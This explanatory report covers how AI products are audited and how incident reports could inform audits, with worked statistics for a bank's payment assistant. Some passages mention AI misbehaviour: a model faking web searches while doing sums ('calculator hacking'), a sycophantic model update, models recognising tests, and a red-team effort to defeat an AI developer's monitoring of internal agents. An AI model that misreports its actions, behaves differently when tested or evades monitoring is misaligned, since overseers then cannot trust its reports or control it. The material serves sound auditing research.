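An auditor of a medical device company can choose which of its complaint files to read. Auditors of most other AI products get far less access, although this varies with the kind of audit.

| Audit | Who carries it out | Main evidence | Does it include incident records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment of a stand-alone high-risk system | Usually the provider itself | Technical documentation and quality procedures | Before the first sale there is only a plan for collecting them |
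| New York City bias audit of a hiring tool | An independent auditor | The tool's past selections | No |
| Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body that the company hires | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | Some, if they fall in the sample |
| Third-party evaluation of a frontier model | An evaluator under contract to the developer | The model's responses to tests | Rarely |

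### The EU's conformity assessment

Stand-alone high-risk systems will not need a conformity assessment until December 2027, so the rules have hardly been put into practice yet. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the vast majority of these systems will go through "internal control", in which the provider assesses its own system. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes the procedure as a form of internal audit. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition need an outside assessor.

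The provider checks its quality procedures and technical documentation against the AI Act's requirements. The documentation includes the monitoring plan and a record of changes to the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these items into questions for the maker of a hiring tool, such as how the plan would detect falling performance and how incident reports feed into later evaluation. Before the first sale, a provider can answer these questions only by describing what it intends to do.

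Once the product is in use, the Act requires the provider to feed monitoring data into its risk management, so incidents should affect the risk file. But the provider has no fixed date for repeating the assessment. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) objects that the Act sets no time limit on claims of conformity. This is true of the declaration that a provider makes after assessing itself, but certificates from outside assessors expire after four or five years at most.

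### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes this as the point at which an updated system legally becomes a new one. As *Update Opacity* (2026) sets out, a change qualifies in either of two cases:

- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
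- The provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and data.

If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider described in advance in the documentation do not count.

An incident alone cannot meet either condition, because it does not change the system. For example, discovering that a hiring tool is biased does not change the tool. The provider still has to investigate and correct the fault, but the incident does not automatically start a new assessment, even though it may well show that the original one was wrong.

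The repair, however, may be a substantial modification. *Update Opacity* lists corrective actions after post-market evidence among the changes providers need to check. Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool in the 2028 example retrains its model on new data to close the gap between ethnic groups. If the documentation did not foresee retraining and the new model's accuracy differs, the provider will probably have to assess the tool again. If it only adjusts the pass mark within a range it had already documented and tested, it probably won't. A thorough repair can therefore cost more than a superficial one. The provider is the first to judge whether its repair is a substantial modification.

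Performance can also fall without any change to the system. Ferrario describes a triage tool in a hospital emergency department during an outbreak of respiratory disease, when the patients are much older than those in the development data. The legal question of whether it is still the same system arises only when the provider starts retraining the model overnight and adds new fairness constraints. The provider insists that it is, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Twelve institutions hold licences for the tool.

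### New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest case of an AI audit that uses data from real use. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bans the use of automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must normally use "historical data" from the tool's actual use. The auditor may use test data only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result.

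The auditor works out what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the "impact ratio". US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

The CV-screening tool passed 60% of majority applicants and 36% of one minority, so its impact ratio would be 0.6. A New York audit could reveal this gap even if nobody had noticed it before the tool was sold. But auditors may pool data from several employers. If nine other retailers of the same size used the tool and it passed 60% of both groups at each, the pooled pass rate for the minority would be 57.6% and the ratio 0.96. The tenth retailer could publish that ratio while still rejecting its own applicants unfairly.

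The law requires employers to publish a summary of the results but not to act on them. The calculation does not use complaints. The department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights and, in its guidance, does not ask auditors to review them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the rest did not make the source clear. Some of the test data consisted of invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which reveal nothing about the tool. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

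A yearly audit should at least show whether a tool is getting better or worse, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. The lack of version numbers also made it difficult to tell whether a different ratio reflected a different tool.

Many employers published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling applicants about the tool from 13 (3%). Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

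These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so an employer without a report may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt or be ignoring its duty. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers of Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

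The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended improvements, including better complaint handling.

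### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit at least once a year.

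Incident records can enter this audit. The standard requires a company to monitor how its AI management system performs, find the causes of failures to meet the requirements and check that its corrections worked. The standard's list of controls includes a plan for telling users about incidents. The general rules for certification bodies require each yearly follow-up to cover how the company handles complaints and the corrections it promised at the last audit. The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

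However, the certificate covers the management system, not the product. If a company's chatbot has given dangerous advice, the auditor may check that staff logged the case, investigated it and corrected the fault, but does not have to test the chatbot again. The company proposes which activities the certificate will cover, so a buyer should check that they include the product. Certification bodies do not normally publish their audit reports, so outsiders can't easily tell how many incident files an auditor opened.

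### Evaluations of frontier models

Outside evaluators such as METR test frontier models for dangerous abilities and, increasingly, for deceptive behaviour. In a survey of this work as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, that set what they could examine and publish. Most could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. A developer's updates sometimes invalidated results before the test was over.

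Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of information a company could give an auditor, including user complaints, internal incident reports and filings with authorities. In practice, evaluators rarely if ever received even basic documentation on how a model had been trained and deployed. The evaluations also covered a single point in time, and companies frequently updated their products without giving evaluators access to reassess the risks.

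Access improved somewhat in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders access similar to an employee's. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was the second such assessment. Neither checked a product awaiting release, but the chief executives of both companies have since committed to further assessments. The paper includes incident reports and agent logs among the records that evaluators could read.

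Even when an evaluator has access to a company's incident records, others may not learn from them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, fearing for their trade secrets. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes that both companies are expanding their work with evaluators while doubts persist about the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who finds a pattern of incidents in one company's files might be unable to warn the evaluators of a similar model elsewhere.

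### Testing the explanations

Timing explains why audits of entirely new products do not use incident data, since no reports exist before release, but it explains little else. Most releases are updates or close relatives of products already in use. By April 2025, for example, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, so OpenAI had a large stock of user feedback on earlier versions when it tested the update that turned out to be sycophantic. New York's auditors do not look at complaints either, even though they work with records from tools already in use.

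Another explanation, which fits only some audits, is that auditors test a model, while incidents involve a product in a particular setting. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators focused heavily on models and seldom examined safeguards across a whole service. An evaluator who had tested only the model behind the dental clinics' purchasing agent would not have seen the software that turned a refused request into an empty list. But some failures come from the model, as GPT-4o's flattery did, and a report of one would be useful even to an evaluator with no other information. The EU's conformity assessment and New York's bias audits also examine a system meant for a specific use, so a narrow focus on models can't be the reason they leave incidents out.

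Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The state laws on frontier models exempt incident reports from public records requests, and New York City sends discrimination complaints to a different agency from the one that enforces its audit law. Hartmann and colleagues add that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms. But under the EU's internal control procedure, the company that writes the incident reports also does the assessment, so secrecy is no obstacle, and a frontier developer can share copies of its own reports with an evaluator. Secrecy prevents auditors from comparing incidents across companies, which matters most for rare failures that each company may have seen only once.

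Incident categories often do not match test categories. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators with access to non-public information mostly study biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, along with deception. They found that California's and New York's frontier laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and that company policies cover them only in part. New York City's audits need only measure differences by sex, race and ethnicity, so a complaint about age or disability falls outside the required calculation. Still, someone whose job it is can usually turn an incident into a test, as OpenAI set out to do with sycophancy.

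There is some direct evidence that companies fear liability. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for one violation repeated every day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Lawyers may therefore advise that breaking the audit law is the smaller risk.

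The same concern could affect incident files. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the EU's revised product liability law expressly covers software, although claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. An audit paper that connects an old complaint to a test the company never changed would help them prove their case. Charnock and colleagues also report that developers may worry that assessors will uncover improprieties that expose them to legal or reputational harm.

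The evidence on liability is mixed. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers publish unfavourable figures. The clients who withheld their reports had already let an auditor see the data, which suggests that fear of liability keeps findings from the public more than it keeps evidence from auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can also protect a company by documenting that it took reasonable care. A company would probably find that argument more persuasive before an incident than after one.

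The last explanation is that nobody pays for models to be evaluated again after release. Philanthropists and the developers themselves fund most evaluations of frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. An evaluator who returns to a released model has less time for the next one, and developers can choose not to invite a critical evaluator again. But money alone would not bring incident data into audits. Employers in New York pay for a new audit every year, and the auditor still calculates the same ratios without looking at complaints.

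Unlike the other kinds of audit, ISO and medical device audits have rules that require the auditor to examine how the company handles complaints. Neither industry practice nor the law requires this of frontier evaluators or New York bias auditors. Fear of liability and a shortage of money help explain why few of them ask about complaints voluntarily.

### Tests that may not need incident data

There are good reasons to keep some tests separate from field reports. It would be reckless to wait for an incident before measuring a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Evaluators sometimes test such abilities on a version with few safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Customers use the version with safeguards, so their complaints would reveal little about the version tested. Evaluators may also need to give every model the same test in order to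 compare them, which is harder if the questions change after each new incident.

Field reports can make a test worse. Because they overrepresent famous failures, an evaluator guided by them alone might spend a week on a fault that affected a handful of people. Published incidents can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then handle the well-known case correctly but still fail on a slightly different one.

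Evaluators also learn from incidents informally, without needing a formal reporting system. Brundage and colleagues checked their proposed scope for frontier audits against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The scope covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with Waymo's cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. Charnock and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach when they argue for examining how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents.

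Auditors can learn informally from an incident only when somebody publishes it in enough detail. Hugging Face did so, but a dental clinic that loses €2,400 on gloves probably won't. A test result may also depend on conditions that nobody thought to vary. For example, the supplier list was always available when the auditor tested the purchasing agent. Auditors therefore need incident data least when they measure the most a model can do, and much more when they assess a company's claim that its product behaves safely in everyday use.

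## Testing an audit's conclusion against reports from use

An auditor who manages to obtain incident data can use it to choose which products to audit, to decide whether an earlier audit's conclusion still holds, and to write new test cases. Checking an earlier conclusion takes some arithmetic, because the auditor can't directly compare a test that found no failures with a set of complaints.

### Choosing what to audit

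There are many more AI products than auditors. In 2021 the researcher Deb Raji proposed a national incident reporting system for the United States that would help decide which products to audit first. Her plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), also included a board to certify auditors and set their standards, and a regulator to arrange certified auditors' access to company data. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission as the regulator, partly because it already had an incident database and a process for vetting outside auditors.

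A year later, Raji and colleagues described how the selection could work. Members of the public would file complaints about algorithmic systems, and a regulator would look for products that drew repeated complaints. It could then invite outside auditors to examine those products, for example through a public tender or a bounty. Raji and colleagues also want auditors to ask narrow questions, because a question about one provision of US housing discrimination law can have a definite answer, while "Is there bias?" leaves an auditor little to test. A cluster of similar complaints helps auditors choose a narrow question, since it usually points to a particular task, group of users and kind of error.

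Complaints have proved informative in other fields. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But some people complain more readily than others, and the direction of the bias varies. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, while early complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau seem, if anything, to have come more often from minority neighbourhoods. Complaints would also miss hidden failures like the CV-screening tool's bias, so it would be sensible to choose some audit targets at random.

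Somebody also has to look for patterns in the complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the database.

### When an audit's conclusion should lapse

Most audits have a date but no condition under which their findings stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues propose to check each part of a company as often as that part changes:

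| Rate of change | Examples | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response | In-depth assessment once or twice a year |
| At identifiable moments | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Event-triggered review |
| Constant | The product's behaviour and settings, the ways people use it | Automated monitoring that alerts the auditor |

They also propose certificates that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the model version, the safety settings, how the company offers the product, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements of its approval must apply to amend it.

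Deciding which changes are large enough is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on what should trigger recertification of an AI system. They also warn auditors against overreacting. If every small update suspended the certificate, a product updated weekly would rarely have a valid one.

A computer can easily check whether the model version has changed, but a conclusion about how often the product fails is harder to check because it depends on what happens to customers after the audit.

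### No failures in 3,000 tests, then 24 complaints

Suppose a bank's AI assistant makes payments for customers. An auditor defines a severe failure as the assistant telling a customer that a payment has gone out when it has not. In January 2027 the auditor tests the assistant on 3,000 conversations, chosen at random to represent what customers ask, and finds no severe failures.

If an audit finds no failures in 3,000 random conversations, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but its 95% upper bound is 0.1%. If one conversation in 1,000 failed, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate the chance would be smaller. A shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide three by the number of tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same reasoning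 to 100,000 conversations, where a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The bound is valid only if the 3,000 cases are independent and representative. Running 30 prompts 100 times each would not count as 3,000 independent cases. Published results often omit the information needed to check this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor the rounding. It also found that developers count results in incompatible ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

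The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. In February, 24 customers report a false payment confirmation. The auditor can compare this with the January result as follows:

1. Calculate the number of failures the audit allows. At the upper bound, this is 0.1% of 200,000, or 200 a month.
2. Convert failures into reports. If customers report a tenth of these failures, the bank should expect up to 20 reports.
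3. Allow for chance. The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. With an average of 20, a month with 24 or more reports occurs about 21% of the time, so February's count is unremarkable.
4. Set an alarm. With an average of 20, a month with 32 or more reports occurs only 0.8% of the time. If the failure rate doubles to 0.2%, the average rises to 40 reports and the alarm sounds in 91% of months.

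The auditor should choose the alarm level before seeing the reports, because afterwards they may be tempted to set it just above the number received. This alarm detects a doubled failure rate well but smaller increases poorly. If the rate rises by half, to 0.15%, the alarm sounds in only 38% of months.

Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. Over a year of monthly checks at an average of 20 reports, the chance of at least one is about 9%. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapt statistical tests that avoid this problem. The tests check whether any group of people is overrepresented among the reports. They update with every report and keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long they run.

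Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the tests on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with the limit set at 10%. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, or between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the method and settings. The fastest result came from a version with only an approximate guarantee. The exercise was also retrospective, and analysts in 2021 would first have needed a reason to look at heart inflammation.

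### How the reporting fraction changes the answer

The bank's calculation depends heavily on the assumption that customers report a tenth of all failures. The same 24 reports could mean very different things:

| Share of failures reported | Failures implied by 24 reports | Implied failure rate | Reports expected at the audit's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 10% | 240 | 0.12% | 20 |
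| 50% | 48 | 0.024% | 100 |

If customers report half of all failures, February's failure rate was about a quarter of the audit's bound. An alarm set at 32 reports could then go off nearly every month even if the assistant were performing well within the bound, so the auditor would need to raise the level to 125 reports. The new alarm would catch a 50% increase in failures about 98% of the time, making it much better than the original.

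If customers report only 2% of failures, the assistant is failing six times as often as the audit allows, but an auditor who assumed they report 10% would see nothing unusual. Auditors therefore have to estimate the reporting fraction, and they should do so for the product in question, because a customer who misses a rent payment will probably complain, while one who receives slightly wrong advice may never notice.

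An auditor can estimate the failure rate by searching a random sample of logs for failures, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose the auditor checks 5,000 of February's conversations against the bank's payment records and finds six false confirmations. The estimated rate is 0.12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.26%. The interval is wide because the sample contains only six failures.

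This sample does not show whether the failure rate is above 0.1%. Even 120 failures in 100,000 conversations would leave some doubt, because the interval would run from just under 0.10% to 0.14%. The January test had no failures and the February sample had six, but that difference could also be due to chance. If the failure rate was the same in both months, there would be about a 6% chance of all six failures occurring in the larger February sample.

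The sample is more useful for checking the reporting fraction. It implies between about 90 and 520 failures in the whole month, so the 24 reports cover between about 5% and 27% of them. That makes both 2% and 50% implausible. The auditor can keep the assumption of 10%, leave the January conclusion in place for now and take another sample in March.

Some customers will also report failures that did not happen, perhaps because they misread a bank statement. The auditor should check each of the 24 reports against the payment records before using the total. Dai, Gradu and colleagues allow for mistaken reports by using a "report-to-incidence ratio", the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. The ratio can exceed one if many reports are mistaken.

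To compare risk between groups of customers, an auditor only needs to know how much the ratio of reports to incidents varies between groups, not the ratio itself. Suppose no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. If customers over 70 have a share of reports that is 1.75 times their share of users, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

### Comparing reports when nobody knows the usage

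An outside auditor may not know how many conversations the assistant handles. Drug safety specialists have a method for such cases, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for similar products. Suppose several banks send complaints about their assistants to a shared database:

| | False payment confirmations | Other complaints | All complaints |
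|---|---|---|---|
| This bank's assistant | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| Other banks' assistants | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 |

False confirmations make up 24 of 300 complaints about this assistant (8%) and 120 of 4,000 about the others (3%), a ratio of about 2.7. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents*, a study of liver drugs, treats a ratio above 2 with at least three cases as worth attention. By that rule, the assistant warrants investigation.

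The ratio can mislead because it also depends on the other complaints. If the bank fixes an annoying menu and the other complaints fall from 276 to 76, the ratio rises to 8 even though false confirmations are no more common. If every kind of failure doubles, so that there are 48 false confirmations among 600 complaints, the ratio stays the same. The ratio will also look normal if all the banks use one supplier's model and share the same fault.

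For these reasons, analysts should not present the ratio as a measure of risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes studies that compared such measures with risks estimated by other methods and found only moderate to weak correlations. The method can still give early warnings. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* describes how the European Medicines Agency evaluated its own statistical screening. In about 54% of the cases with a clinically important side effect, the screening detected the problem significantly earlier than routine monitoring.

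Early warnings are of little use if nobody follows them up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of warnings from this kind of analysis remained unverified. A public AI incident database that published ratios without paying anyone to investigate them would probably have the same problem, and companies would reasonably object to being listed in it.

### How the comparison can go wrong

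Publicity can set off a false alarm, just as it can inflate the public incident databases. If a newspaper writes about the bank's assistant in March and customers begin to report 20% of failures instead of 10%, the bank should expect 40 reports instead of 20, even if the failure rate stays at 0.1%. That increase would very probably set off the alarm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage, social media and legal cases among the influences on drug reports, and notes that several people may report the same case. The auditor should remove duplicates, check when each failure happened and take a new sample of logs, since an article does not change how many failures the logs contain.

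Counts based on news stories are a particularly poor substitute for a complaints channel. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

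After an update, reports about the old version are weak evidence about the new one. If the bank changes the assistant in the middle of March, the auditor has to start counting again, with ten reports expected for the rest of the month. To keep false alarms below 1%, the auditor would have to set the alarm level for that half-month at 19 reports. The chance of catching a doubled failure rate would then be about 62%, compared with 91% for a full month. A company that updates a product every week may never collect enough reports on any one version. The auditor could combine reports from different versions if the changes clearly do not affect payments, but should record the reasons.

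The comparison also fails if the January tests did not resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. The OpenAI researchers had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with earlier models, then used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

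Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. In the bank's case, the test payment system might always respond promptly, while the real one sometimes doesn't. The calculated bound of 0.1% would then apply to a system that customers never use, and an alarm based on it would be unreliable. The six failures in February's logs would still be good evidence, because they come from real conversations.

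Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every category of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations based on real ones looked much more like real use.

### Events that should trigger a review on their own

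Some failures are too rare to measure with any of these counts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. At 200,000 conversations a month, the bank's assistant would produce such a failure about once every four years. An auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure to bound the rate at one in 10 million. If the auditor waited for a statistically unusual number of catastrophes, the review would come far too late.

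A single event is also enough to disprove some claims. Suppose the January audit found that the assistant cannot send more than €10,000 without a second approval. One payment of €15,000 without that approval proves this wrong, regardless of how many million other payments went through correctly. The auditor and the bank should therefore agree in advance which events start a review and what happens to the audit's conclusion in the meantime:

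| Event | Conclusion in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32 reports of false confirmations in a month | Severe failures occur in at most 0.1% of conversations | Check the reports, look for publicity and sample the logs |
| A new model or new permissions | The January tests describe the current product | Repeat the affected tests and restart the count |
| A large payment without the second approval | The approval safeguard works | Suspend this conclusion at once and investigate |
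| A severe incident at another company that uses the same model | The model has no serious fault that the tests missed | Try to reproduce the incident in a test copy |

The review need not repeat the whole audit, since a failed approval check, for example, may have no bearing on whether the assistant treats older customers fairly. If the review finds that the event was unrelated to the audited product, the auditor can restore the conclusion and record why. The agreement also needs to give the auditor a way to learn of these events, because otherwise the bank alone would decide whether to mention them.

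### Turning failures into new test cases

An incident can still be used to test later versions long after the review. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records each step of an agent's work, including what its tools returned. To test a new model, the system gives it the same tool results and compares its reasoning and final verdict with the originals. The bank could replay February's six false confirmations this way before each update, without touching any customer's account.

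A replay is less reliable if the new model takes different steps from the old one. It may request a payment record that the old model never requested, so the recording has no result to return. Testers can have another model generate a plausible result. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents, giving the second model access to the original conversation, the code and examples of past tool results. A model acting as judge then picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

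New tests should also vary the circumstances of an incident, so that a model cannot pass just because its developer corrected the original case. If a model gave a false confirmation because the payment service timed out, the auditor should test slow responses, missing responses and payments that fail after the service has accepted them.

A fixed checklist can miss a new problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from the pre-release version of an agent that interacts with people in real time. Reviewers' average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the scores on the technical checklist barely changed. Nearly all the ratings came from one reviewer, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the ratings showed a decline that the checklist did not measure, and the faulty version never reached users. Auditors should read some conversations without a checklist and write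 new tests for what they find.

However, a collection of old failures is a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation, which uses representative conversations, with a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the old prompts did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, though, the simulation's rate forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

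The bank's auditor therefore needs two sets of tests. The first uses past failures and variations on them to check that repaired faults have not returned. The second is a fresh random sample of ordinary conversations, which the auditor can use to calculate a failure rate. Adding the old failures to this sample would make the rate misleading, because the sample would no longer represent what customers ask.

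Auditors without access to private logs can try using public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it for recent OpenAI models were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. They were much worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, partly because WildChat consists mainly of short chats, so it would be a weak basis for auditing an assistant that makes payments.

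Williams and colleagues also recommend that developers publish their forecasts before release and check them afterwards using the same measurement method. The bank's auditor could do this by stating the expected failure rate, the assumed reporting fraction and the alarm level in the January report. Anyone with the later figures could then check whether the audit was right.

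## Reforms to reporting duties, investigation and auditors' access

The bank's auditor could check January's conclusion only because the bank shared its complaints and logs. Most auditors have no right to see such records, and many providers aren't required to create or keep them. Several groups have proposed changes to reporting or to audits, but few have worked out how to use the results of one in the other.

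The best evidence about reporting duties comes from older industries. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that the designers of any such system face, and each choice affects what an auditor can later learn:

| Choice | Options | What it means for an auditor |
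|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | How candid the reports are |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders; companies or government | Which parts of the story are on file |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whether bias and stolen model weights appear at all |
| Level of risk | Hazards, hazardous situations, near misses or harm | How many weak controls come to light before anyone is hurt |
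| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether an empty file means anything |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether the auditor can trace a report to a product |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Whether anyone examines the product again |

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they studied only US systems. Their cases are better evidence of how a reporting system can fail than of how much reporting is needed for AI.

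In the summer of 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would write these choices into law, but neither has been enacted. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers only reporting, while the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines reporting with yearly audits.

### What aviation gains by keeping reports away from enforcement

In US aviation, NASA handles confidential reports rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake can normally avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

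Pilots are more willing to report to an agency that cannot punish them, and reports to NASA have revealed hazards that no other source had recorded. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may be more reluctant than other agencies to invite reports that make its own work look bad. The NTSB also benefits from having no power to regulate. Companies take part in its investigations more readily, partly because it gives them access to information about the accident.

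Only some of this would carry over to AI. The FAA runs several of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details. Wei and Heim also warn that a relationship as close as the FAA's with the airlines could let AI companies capture their regulator. In rail, the attempt to copy NASA's system attracted few companies, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

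Reports may also be hard to anonymize, because there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name might not hide its identity. If NASA-style editing did hide it, the report would be of little use to that company's auditor, who needs the product, the version and the date. A confidential channel could still warn every evaluator that, for example, purchasing agents sometimes treat an empty supplier list as permission to buy from anyone, but it couldn't replace named incident files.

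### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate of up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. There is therefore much to learn from near misses, but a regulator who receives 300 harmless reports for each serious one may overlook the serious one.

The workload would be considerable. Suppose a provider has five harmful incidents a year, near misses occur at that upper rate, and each report takes two hours, as NHTSA estimates for its crash reports. The provider would spend about 3,000 hours a year on 1,500 near misses, which is more than one full-time job. A frontier developer could easily staff this, but a ten-person company could not. An authority that supervised 50 such providers would receive 75,000 reports a year.

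Providers do not have to send every near miss to the government. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would report one only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's action or luck. Similarly, in the international reporting system for nuclear power, countries collect reports themselves and pass on only those that others can learn from. An AI provider could keep a full list of near misses, report those in which something other than its safeguards prevented serious harm, and let an auditor sample the rest.

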